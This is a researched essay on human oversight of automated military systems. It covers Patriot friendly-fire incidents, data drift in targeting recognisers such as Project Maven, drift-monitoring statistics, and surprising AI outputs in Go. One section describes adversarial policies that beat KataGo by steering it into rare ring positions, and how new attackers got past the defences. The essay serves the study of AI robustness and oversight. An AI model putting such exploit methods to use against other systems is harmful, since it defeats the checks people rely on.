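The crew could have asked headquarters whether a friendly aircraft was due, but relaying the question might have taken much of the minute they had. They could also have compared the track with the published return procedure, since the Tornado was flying at the prescribed speed and height. Waiting would probably have worked too, because the board thought the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the Army had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on identifying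 false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found the crew had followed the rules.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew decided to launch, so a person made the final judgement, but with almost no evidence beyond the label. The Tornado's missing IFF reply may have looked like confirmation, but it was already one of the criteria for the label.

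### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned the launchers to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what followed. One battery identified an F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the jet as a missile and decided that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Two Patriot missiles were fired at the jet, killing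 its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The summary does not explain the misidentification. Hawley attributes it to radar interference, which produced a false ballistic missile track. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, adds that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and tracked the same aircraft. Patriot's newer interceptor has its own seeker for the final approach. Hawley believes the interceptor looked for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and locked onto the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, the crew may not have known an aircraft was there.

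Accounts of the launch also conflict. According to the Central Command summary, the command centre ordered it. Hawley says the tactical director there ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation also found violations of standard launch procedures, but gives no details. If Hawley is right, the safeguard that commanders had added after the first accident contributed to the second, because it meant that an order to prepare the launchers caused one to fire.

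The tactical director could have checked which mode the batteries were in before giving the order, or looked for confirmation from a different kind of sensor. It isn't clear how much time the director had, though the second battery's report came within seconds of the first. The Army's board of inquiry decided that the director had enough evidence to abort after the launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley attributes that finding to hindsight bias, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

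### A defence against missile attack in a sky full of friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and described a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in the 30 days of fighting, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

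This resembles the prior probability shift described earlier for the winter supply road. Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. In a heavy attack with one friendly flight for each missile, only about one "missile" label in 10,000 is wrong. With 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, there are 0.4 false "missile" labels for every correct one, so about 29% are wrong. The software's error rates are the same in both situations, but an operator should be far more willing to question a "missile" label in the second.

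The same example shows why agreement between the two batteries could mislead people. If a second radar makes its mistakes independently, a second "missile" label cuts the chance that the label is wrong from 29% to about 0.004%. If it makes the same mistake whenever the first one does, the chance stays at 29%. Two Patriot radars tracking the same aircraft may be closer to the second case. By contrast, the ground radar Petrov relied on was unlikely to share the satellites' fault.

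The real error rate was also high. US units fired in 11 engagements, two of which (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Yet the crews had good reasons to trust Patriot. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and no ballistic missile caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. The Board's summary does not include how often crews rejected a false missile label, so we can't calculate their correction rate.

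The crews were poorly prepared to question the system. Hawley reports that after the Gulf War the Army reduced both their training and their experience. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he writes that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and train them through routine drills. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but the Army did not cover this in the crews' training. The Army's own board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

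Even a well-trained crew would have found it hard to stay alert. The general who asked for Hawley's review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which is a particularly severe form of the out-of-the-loop problem.

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16, and its pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says the battery was believed to be an enemy system. According to *Machine Failing*, pilots were already afraid to fly in areas that Patriots were tracking, because the radars locked onto their aircraft so often. Both the pilots and the operators who had trusted a faulty label had too little reliable information about who was friendly.

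### What went wrong and which fixes followed

The inquiries and later analyses support four explanations, which imply different fixes.

| Explanation | Evidence | Fix it implies | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained crews | Routine drills and inexperienced operators | Longer training with confusing, unexpected cases | Training now covers similar incidents and how to question a label, but is not much longer, Hawley said in 2017 |
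| Misplaced trust | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Tell crews that it can be wrong and give them more control | The Army added checks before firing, and the Air Force took over authority to approve shots |
| Faulty classification | Broad missile criteria and a false track | Match the criteria to the local threat and improve tracking | The Army developed new software to address many of the problems |
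| Missing identification links | A failed transponder, missing codes and poor communications | Reliable IFF and a shared picture of the airspace | British recommendations included an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure |

The failure of the identification links is the most convincing explanation for the Tornado's loss, since one reply to a Mode 4 query would have saved it. The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq and in many earlier exercises, and it could not understand why nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also said that electronic identification had "low reliability".

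Better IFF might not have saved the F/A-18. If the track was false, there was no transponder to reply, so the lack of a response would have looked the same as a real missile's. Better tracking software would have dealt with the cause more directly, and a separate sensor might have exposed the false track.

*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably would not have substantially reduced the risk, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the system. This argument is strong if experience only means more hours watching correct labels, but weaker if training includes the system's known faults. The Army knew from testing that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. An experienced operator who did not know this had little reason to hesitate, while a newer one who did might have waited a few seconds to see whether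 the track changed course.

The study instead blames the way the military buys software. Developers settle the design early and collect operators' views near the end, when changes are expensive. One of its examples is a Patriot failure in 1991, when a timing error that grew during long continuous operation caused a battery to miss a missile, which struck a US barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Even an alert operator could not be expected to catch that error from the display. Specialists had already written a software fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

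This explanation accounts well for why known faults remained in Patriot. The evidence is weaker for the proposed remedy, which is to develop software in short cycles with frequent user feedback. The study's successful example is flight-planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and a mistake in that software was much less likely to kill someone immediately than a mistake in Patriot. According to the study, continuous updates may also be unsuitable for systems such as nuclear command and control.

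Hawley agrees about the buying process but puts more emphasis on the operators. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, and an officer who worked on the later investigation told him that his paper had predicted what happened in Iraq. A warning given beforehand is better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards, although Hawley has an interest in being right. He accepts that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors people will make but not when or how often, so an army can't use his analysis to work out how many shoot-downs better training would prevent.

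More human control can also make a weapon too slow to use. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck. He still thinks a highly automatic mode is necessary against a large missile attack, when people could not keep up. It is difficult to decide when to use that mode and who should notice that conditions no longer suit it.

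### Later shoot-downs

Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script and operators faced something they had not practised. The problem therefore persisted after the first round of fixes. Later friendly-fire cases involved other weapons, and their reported causes have more to do with people.

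In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The first hit its target, and the jet's crew ejected. The second missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that an investigation found the accident entirely avoidable. It blamed miscommunication, oversights, rushed training and failed equipment, and found that the commanding officer had "low situational awareness". The cruiser's crew was also under pressure because an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces had come earlier than expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. These findings describe people with poor equipment who misunderstood the situation, not a weapon that fired because nobody vetoed it. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. It would be useful to know why, since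 someone may have caught the mistake.

On 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. All six crew members ejected safely. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles after the aircraft appeared on radar and were declared hostile. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that Congressional Research Service data listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. The data support the finding that allies shot them down, but do not show who or what first classified them as enemies.

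If the Journal's sources are right, a person fired in Kuwait, and people also controlled the launches from the *Gettysburg*. Giving operators more authority, as the Defense Science Board recommended for Patriot, would not have been enough to prevent either incident. Better identification and a shared picture of the airspace could have helped in both, because a person who has to decide within a minute depends on that information as much as a computer does.

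## Tracking changes in the field for military recognition and targeting models

Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles were too broad for Iraq from the start of the war. But a learned recogniser can start out accurate and get worse within months, even if nobody touches its software, because the scenes in front of the camera change. Engineers call this data drift, a distribution shift that builds up while a system is in use. Operators may keep trusting the recogniser because it worked well earlier.

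### Why accuracy falls in the field

Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, began in 2017 with models for detecting objects in drone video. Its first users included US forces in Somalia and Afghanistan. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the project, says in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026) that the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022.

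A sensor's condition can change too. In Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson says that ocean spray on the lens of a small drone boat could stop an algorithm from tracking a ship. A sailor who saw the video would probably notice the wet lens, but the boat is meant to work without a sailor.

The enemy causes other changes. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden copies of their rocket launchers had drawn Russian cruise missiles. In 2024, Russian crews began covering tanks with sheet-metal sheds to protect them from drones, and the sheds also hid the turret and gun. An enemy can see which vehicles survive and copy them, so this kind of drift tends towards whatever the recogniser handles worst. A human reviewer who has heard about the sheds can recognise one, but a good decoy is meant to fool people as well.

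Armies find it hard to measure how much changes in the field reduce a model's accuracy, because the right answers arrive late or never. Later images may show what a strike destroyed, but a tank that the model missed leaves no record to check. The number of detections may also stay the same while accuracy falls, as in this invented example with 1,000 vehicles a day.

| | Summer | Snow |
|---|---|---|
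| Enemy tanks present | 100 | 100 |
| Tanks that the recogniser labels correctly | 90 | 50 |
| Other vehicles that it labels "enemy tank" | 10 | 50 |
| "Enemy tank" labels on the screen | 100 | 100 |
| Share of those labels that are right | 90% | 50% |

A commander who follows only the daily total would see no difference.

### What the public figures show

The best-known figures come from a US Air Force experiment with a program for recognising surface-to-surface missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a talk about it by Major General Daniel Simpson. Developers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. On the second kind of data, the program was right only about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%.

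The 90% figure was the model's confidence, although the headline presented it as a success rate. The viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test doesn't show which caused the errors. The gap between confidence and accuracy is still alarming for anyone who uses confidence to decide when to call a person. With the 75% threshold worked out earlier, the system would not call anyone, even though three in four of its answers were wrong.

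York (2024) reports in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results* that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. The figures come from a Bloomberg report, and Military Times attributes them to Pentagon data and puts Maven's rate below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. They date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to Maven's current models.

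York reports Maven's accuracy in snow but not the soldiers', and the case for human oversight depends on how accurate the soldiers are. If they stayed near 84% in snow, they would do better to ignore Maven's labels and use its detections only as places to look. If they also fell to 30%, their approval would add little.

"Accuracy" can also mean different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first fielded algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, says that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true of the same model. For example, if it found 80 of 100 vehicles but also labeled 100 rocks as vehicles, 56% of its detections would be wrong.

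### How often developers retrain the models

Developers can retrain a model on images from the new conditions. In the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, according to Manson, US forces gathered more satellite images and asked companies such as Microsoft to improve the algorithms overnight. They trained the models on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which ran much of this work, later followed a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024).

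Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, which they can quickly retrain as the battlefield changes, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. These models also fit on cheap chips inside drones. The paper shows that fast retraining is possible, but it doesn't give a retraining rate for Ukrainian drones or measure how much accuracy each update recovered, so it's unclear whether retraining keeps up with changes on the battlefield.

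On a 90-day release cycle, a model released in mid-November would have learned mostly from autumn images and could operate in snow for three months before the next regular release. Overnight retraining avoids that delay but leaves less time for testing. A model trained on images of a tank column on a road may come to rely on that formation, and could do worse on a single tank in a wood. Developers therefore need to test each new version on old conditions as well as new ones.

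Retraining can also make an operator's experience obsolete. Someone who has learned that the recogniser confuses grain trucks with launchers may keep looking for that mistake after an update has removed it and introduced another.

The supply of model maintenance and training images can also fail. Kraus recounts that after Google left Maven, another company maintained Maven's algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Photographs of enemy equipment are scarce because Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from many angles than pedestrians, according to the report on the Air Force test. Developers fill some of the gap with artificial images, which may not resemble the next real change in the field.

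### Comparing new images with a reference sample

Retraining helps only if somebody notices that the model needs it. Monitoring starts with a reference sample, a set of images with known answers on which the army tested the model and found it good enough. Staff then sort the reference images and the incoming ones into the same categories and compare the share of images in each category.

A common measure of the difference is the population stability index (PSI). If *p* is a category's share of the reference sample and *q* is its share of the new images, then

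PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) · ln(*p*/*q*),

summed over all categories. No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The index is 0 when the two mixes are identical. Suppose that the recogniser's reference sample was mostly summer images and that snow has since become common.

| Condition | Reference share, *p* | New share, *q* | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
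| Summer | 70% | 30% | 0.339 |
| Autumn | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Snow | 5% | 40% | 0.728 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 1.08 |

Snow contributes most because its share has grown eightfold. The customary alarm level is 0.25, so this change is far beyond it.

The alarm level is a convention from credit scoring and has no fixed connection to accuracy. The next table shows the same change building up over three months, assuming the recogniser is wrong on 5% of summer and autumn images and 30% of snow images.

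| Period | Summer / autumn / snow | PSI against the reference | PSI against the previous period | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70 / 25 / 5 | | | 6.3% |
| Month 1 | 62 / 28 / 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 7.5% |
| Month 2 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Month 3 | 30 / 30 / 40 | 1.08 | 0.24 | 15% |

If staff keep the original reference, the index passes 0.25 in the second month. If they compare each month with the one before, the alarm never sounds, even though the error rate more than doubles. Monitoring that keeps updating its reference can therefore miss slow drift.

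The index can also raise false alarms. If the summer and autumn shares swapped, the PSI would be 0.93, but the error rate would stay at 6.3%. Small samples cause false alarms as well. With a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly the number of categories minus one, divided by the number of new images. For ten categories and 50 images, that is 0.18.

The index also depends on the categories people choose. If they use seasons, a tank with a sheet-metal shed on it in July counts as "summer", so the index would not change. Developers can instead compare features that the network computes, or track the labels it produces. IQT, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, describes a running score that rises when a classifier predicts some labels much more or less often than expected. Developers can calculate it without knowing the correct labels,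 and it could detect a change like the one on the winter supply road. It would not detect the snow in the first table of this section, because the number of "enemy tank" labels stayed at 100.

### Testing whether a change harms accuracy

It is more useful to test whether the model still works on the new images. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a test for this, called the Detectron, that doesn't need the right answers for those images.

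One method is to train a second classifier of the same type as the first. It must give the same answers as the original on the training data but disagree as often as it can on a batch of new images. Agreement takes priority because, with a batch of 20 images, each disagreement counts 1/21 as much as agreement on one training example, so even 20 disagreements count less than one agreement.

If the new images resemble the training data, the second classifier can't disagree much with the original model without also getting familiar images wrong. But if it can label every white tank "other" without changing any answer on the summer images, the training data doesn't determine how to classify a white tank, and the original model's answer is partly luck.

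Some disagreement is possible even on familiar images, so the researchers train another set of classifiers to disagree on a batch of those. The test raises an alarm if disagreement is much higher on the new images than on the familiar ones. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the test outperformed earlier methods, especially with as few as ten new images. An established method that compares the model's output probabilities needed about 200 images to detect several artificial changes, such as cropping and rotation.

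An alarm from the Detectron means that the model may be unreliable, though its answers on white tanks could still be correct. The researchers' proof covers only a version that sets aside some of the new images for measuring disagreement. The practical test reuses the same images to save data, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Like an OOD detector, neither version can reveal that an ally has captured some enemy tanks.

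### Deciding what to do about drift

Staff need labelled images to measure how bad the problem is. They should draw the images at random from everything the camera recorded, including scenes where the recogniser found nothing, and labellers shouldn't see the recogniser's answers first. Where possible, labellers also need better evidence than the original picture, such as a later image or a report from troops nearby, because otherwise their own mistakes in the snow become the standard for judging the recogniser.

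A hundred labelled images may be too few to show that the recogniser has got worse. In the second month of the example, the true error rate is 10%. If the recogniser gets 10 of 100 images wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%, which still includes the original 6.3%. If it gets 40 of 400 wrong, the interval narrows to between 7.4% and 13.3%, which excludes the original rate.

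The army can then retrain the recogniser, restrict it or withdraw it. Restricting it might mean using it only over bare ground, or letting it suggest where to look without naming what is there. Withdrawal makes sense if analysts do better alone and have time for the work. If the army retrains the recogniser, it still needs to restrict the old version in the meantime and retest the operators along with the new version. Commanders would do well to set the limits for each step before the recogniser enters service, because there will be strong reasons to keep it running in the middle of an offensive.

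### What operators and commanders can see

Soldiers have noticed drift without any of these statistics. Probasco interviewed some from the 18th Airborne Corps who saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed. Although it still worked, they consulted the developers and quickly improved it. This is good evidence that experienced users can catch a gradual decline, but these soldiers had unusual advantages. Developers attended the Corps' exercises, and the organisers of an exercise know where the practice targets are.

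The first operators in Somalia stopped using the software because its algorithms marked everything and the marks flickered on and off. They flickered because the software judged each video frame separately.

Newer software shows its results more neatly, which may make drift harder to see. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines detections with many other data sources on one map. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* reports that operators use its "Target Workbench" to approve or reject targets, rank them and send orders to weapons. One officer described his approvals to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Nobody could tell from a record of his clicks whether he was quickly checking a good list or not paying attention.

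The number of targets matters, but it does not determine whether human review is meaningful. Ukraine's Avengers system identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, whose contributors worry that human checks will become a rubber stamp. At 30 seconds each, 12,000 checks would take 100 hours, or a week's work for three people. At five minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours, or a week's work for about 25 people. The 18th Airborne Corps has roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, and Army leaders hope that such units will make 1,000 decisions an hour. At that rate, each decision would get at most 72 seconds of one person's time, even if all 20 did nothing else.

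Looking at one target at a time might be enough to recognise a tank, but it is not enough to detect drift. That requires comparing incoming images with a reference sample, and different people may hold the two. The developer knows the training data but may never see classified images from the field. Manson says that companies cannot follow how the military uses their tools on classified networks. The operator sees the field images but may not know what data the model was trained on. The commander sees a proposed target that other people have already approved.

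In 2023 and 2024, Manson found six points in the targeting process where a person had a role. With Maven, computers were replacing the person at three of them, and the person was becoming a supervisor at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision. But fewer people now handle the raw material, and Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding (GZERO Media, 2026). Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

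Narrow uses make drift easier to notice. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, a US Air Force general, argues that people who use AI for a limited task keep a good sense of what its results should look like. An army could help them by showing, beside each detection, the recogniser's latest measured accuracy in similar conditions and the date of the test. An operator who reads "snow: 30%, tested last week" has a reason to slow down that they wouldn't get from the image alone.

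### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile destroyed a primary school in Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports an estimated 120 children killed, while the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the total at over 170 deaths, most of them students. US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible.

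The reported cause is outdated data. The military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, and it later became a school. According to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times findings, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, so commanders never got the note. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, and the imagery was seven years old.

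A person noticed the error years before the strike, but the correction did not reach the people who could act on it. The repeated reviews were also a weaker safeguard than they sound, because reviewers who consult the same outdated record tend to make the same mistake, like two Patriot radars tracking the same aircraft.

The role of AI is unsettled. The Decoder reports that the language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson says language models sped up the process but did not find targets through computer vision. Neither account shows that a model selected the school or misread an image of it. Commanders can also use an optional procedure to check the intelligence behind a target, but it isn't clear whether they used it here.

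Minab is therefore not an established case of distribution shift, because nobody has shown that a model received data unlike its training data. Monitoring the recogniser's inputs would not have found the outdated database entry. A warning about the age of the imagery might have found it, as might an automatic comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts favour. Keating notes that Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. That will help only if the software can access records like the 2019 note.

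### The Chinese ship report

People also handled the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, mentioned earlier. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, write that it circulated across the US military in the spring and immediately caused alarm. The military started planning, and the report's readers seem to have treated it as a reason to hurry.

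Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, but too little is public to be sure. The AI may have misread a document or invented a detail, or the analyst may have misunderstood a correct answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told him that bad officers have always left out their sources. With AI, she said, it is easier to feel confident and harder to see the source. If she is right, reviewers further up the chain need to know which statements in a report came from a model and what evidence supports them.

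There is even less evidence of distribution shift here than in the Minab case. To establish it, someone would have to show that the same AI handled similar cargo questions well and failed on this one because it was unlike them. The late correction shows that a review can work after an operation has begun, which is a reason to keep a way of calling planes back. It is weak evidence of how often such reviews work, because a false report that nobody catches may never be identified as false.

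## Deciding whether a surprising output is an insight or an error

Analysts could have checked the false report about the Chinese ship against facts they understood. Overseers have a harder task when a model usually judges better than they do. A strange output may then be a failure or a discovery they can't yet follow, and both look wrong. Overseers will pass on the model's failures if they accept every strange output, and lose the benefit of its better judgment if they reject them all.

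The board game Go is well suited to studying this because programs play far better than people and the final score shows who was right. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, each trying to enclose more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

### AlphaGo's strange moves

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Its neural networks suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search explored how the game might continue. The developers had first trained it to imitate strong human players, then had it play against itself.

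Most professionals would not have considered AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Google estimated from its data that a person would play it once in 10,000 times. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes the move as the apparent turning point, and Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead. AlphaGo's estimate had put it ahead from the middle of the game, but professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning, which made even DeepMind's team less confident.

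In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) still presents move 37 as a sign that AI was ready for scientific problems. But people remember the move because AlphaGo won, so it is weak evidence of how often such successes happen, as is Petrov's decision.

In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which Google also rated at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo answered it badly while estimating its chance of winning at 70%. The estimate collapsed only at move 87, and a series of very poor moves followed. The commentator David Ormerod thought the search had discarded the crucial line of play as unpromising, although nobody had yet analysed the program's calculations. An overseer who trusted the estimate would have had no warning for eight moves.

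Even AlphaGo's developers were unsure how to judge its play in the fifth game. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) wrote that an early move "looked like a mistake" but could have been creative and effective. He also said that AlphaGo had won after a "bad mistake" early in the game. Michael Redmond, a professional player, suspected that it had missed a sequence that people learn as a pattern but that is hard to calculate from scratch.

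Some of AlphaGo's moves looked wrong only because observers assumed it had a different goal. It maximised its chance of winning, not its margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by one and a half points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. It therefore gave up points in ways commentators took for blunders. In the third game, it left a complicated local fight and played elsewhere, and analysts concluded that it was already far enough ahead to do so. Overseers who know what a model is optimising will raise fewer false alarms.

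### Weak play that beats a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it became good at beating KataGo but still plays like a novice and loses to human amateurs.

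The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is more than enough for KataGo to play better than any person. With 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

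A strong player on the research team analysed a game in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker began its encirclement at move 74 and took more than 100 moves to complete it. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

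KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed that its network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. Rings are also very rare in normal games. The attacker creates a distribution shift by steering the game into positions that rarely came up when KataGo played against itself.

This is a clear case of people spotting an error that a much stronger model missed. But the strong player studied the game knowing that KataGo had lost, and the researchers did not test whether an overseer seeing a 99% estimate on the screen during play would have intervened. KataGo's mistake was to ignore a threat and play elsewhere, which AlphaGo had done correctly against Lee. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Once they published it, other people learned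 to beat several top programs the same way.

Developers then tried to remove the flaw. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against three kinds of defence. The table gives the attackers' results when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Start some of KataGo's training games from positions with rings (version of May 2024) | 56% |
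| Alternate nine times between training an attacker and retraining the program | 42% |
| Replace the network with a vision transformer, a different design | 78% |

The defended programs usually beat the attacks they had trained on, but lost to variations that people find only subtly different and no harder to handle. One attacker also found a new weakness, getting a December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. *ResTNet* (2024) combines two network designs and made the original ring attack succeed less often, but Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as still vulnerable.

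Later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat. The win rates also come from attackers that searched for weaknesses, so they don't show how often a program would fail by chance, as a vehicle recogniser might in snow. An enemy, however, might search for a recogniser's weaknesses in the same way. The more worrying result for an overseer is that fixing a known error did not remove close variations of it.

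### How much a surprise reveals

The Go games show that surprising outputs can be right or wrong, and an overseer needs to know which is more likely. Suppose that 80% of a model's errors surprise its overseer, but only 5% of its correct outputs do. If the model is wrong on 2% of cases, then among 1,000 outputs, 16 of the 20 errors and 49 of the 980 correct outputs are surprising. A surprising output therefore has a 16/65, or about 25%, chance of being wrong.

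Now suppose conditions change and the error rate rises to 30%. Among 1,000 outputs, 240 of the 300 errors and 35 of the 700 correct outputs are surprising, so a surprising output is wrong 87% of the time. If accepting a wrong output is as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the overseer should accept a surprising output in the first case and reject it in the second.

A stronger model will often be right for reasons its overseer doesn't understand, so more of its correct outputs will be surprising. The last column of the table shows how this changes the error rate above which an overseer does more good than harm by overriding every surprising output, assuming only two possible answers.

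| Correct outputs that surprise the overseer | Surprising outputs that are wrong, at a 2% error rate | Surprising outputs that are wrong, at a 30% error rate | Error rate at which overriding breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 87% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 8% | 63% | 20% |
| 40% | 4% | 46% | 33% |

In the bottom row, overriding every surprising output does more harm than good even when the model is wrong in 30% of cases. In every 100 cases, the overseer would correct 24 errors but spoil 28 correct outputs. The overseer notices as many of the model's errors as before, but can no longer tell them from surprising outputs that are correct.

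An overseer could also track how often surprises occur. In the top row, 6.5% of outputs are surprising at the lower error rate and 27.5% at the higher one, a noticeable change. In the bottom row, the share rises only from 41% to 52%, which someone who isn't counting could easily miss. A rise in surprises also may not mean more errors, because snow can make correct outputs look strange too.

Surprise therefore helps an overseer only alongside separate evidence that conditions have changed. That evidence could come from a weather report, a recent sample of labelled images or an alert from an out-of-distribution detector. Even good evidence of a shift becomes less useful as the model becomes more capable than the overseer, because it doesn't show which surprising outputs are wrong.

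### Patterns that people cannot read

A person may also be unable to see why a correct output is correct. The philosopher Cameron Buckner discussed this possibility in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020, drawing on an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. Ilyas's team slightly altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, then trained a new network on the altered photographs and their wrong labels. These labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still did much better than chance at classifying unaltered photographs.

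The slight alterations must therefore have contained information that helps to identify objects, although people can't read it. Buckner argued that such patterns might be worth investigating scientifically or might be artefacts of how networks process images. A lens flare, for example, is an artefact that carries real information about the light and the camera, but someone who takes it for an object in the sky is mistaken. Checking whether a network's output makes sense to a person isn't enough to tell which kind of pattern the network uses.

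If Buckner is right, an overseer's failure to find a reason for an output is only weak evidence that the output is wrong. But a pattern can be real and still fail in new conditions. The brown earth around the tanks in the summer photographs was a useful clue, but it stopped being useful once snow covered the ground. Ilyas and colleagues show that the patterns work on photographs like those in the original collection, but an overseer in unfamiliar conditions needs to know whether they work elsewhere.

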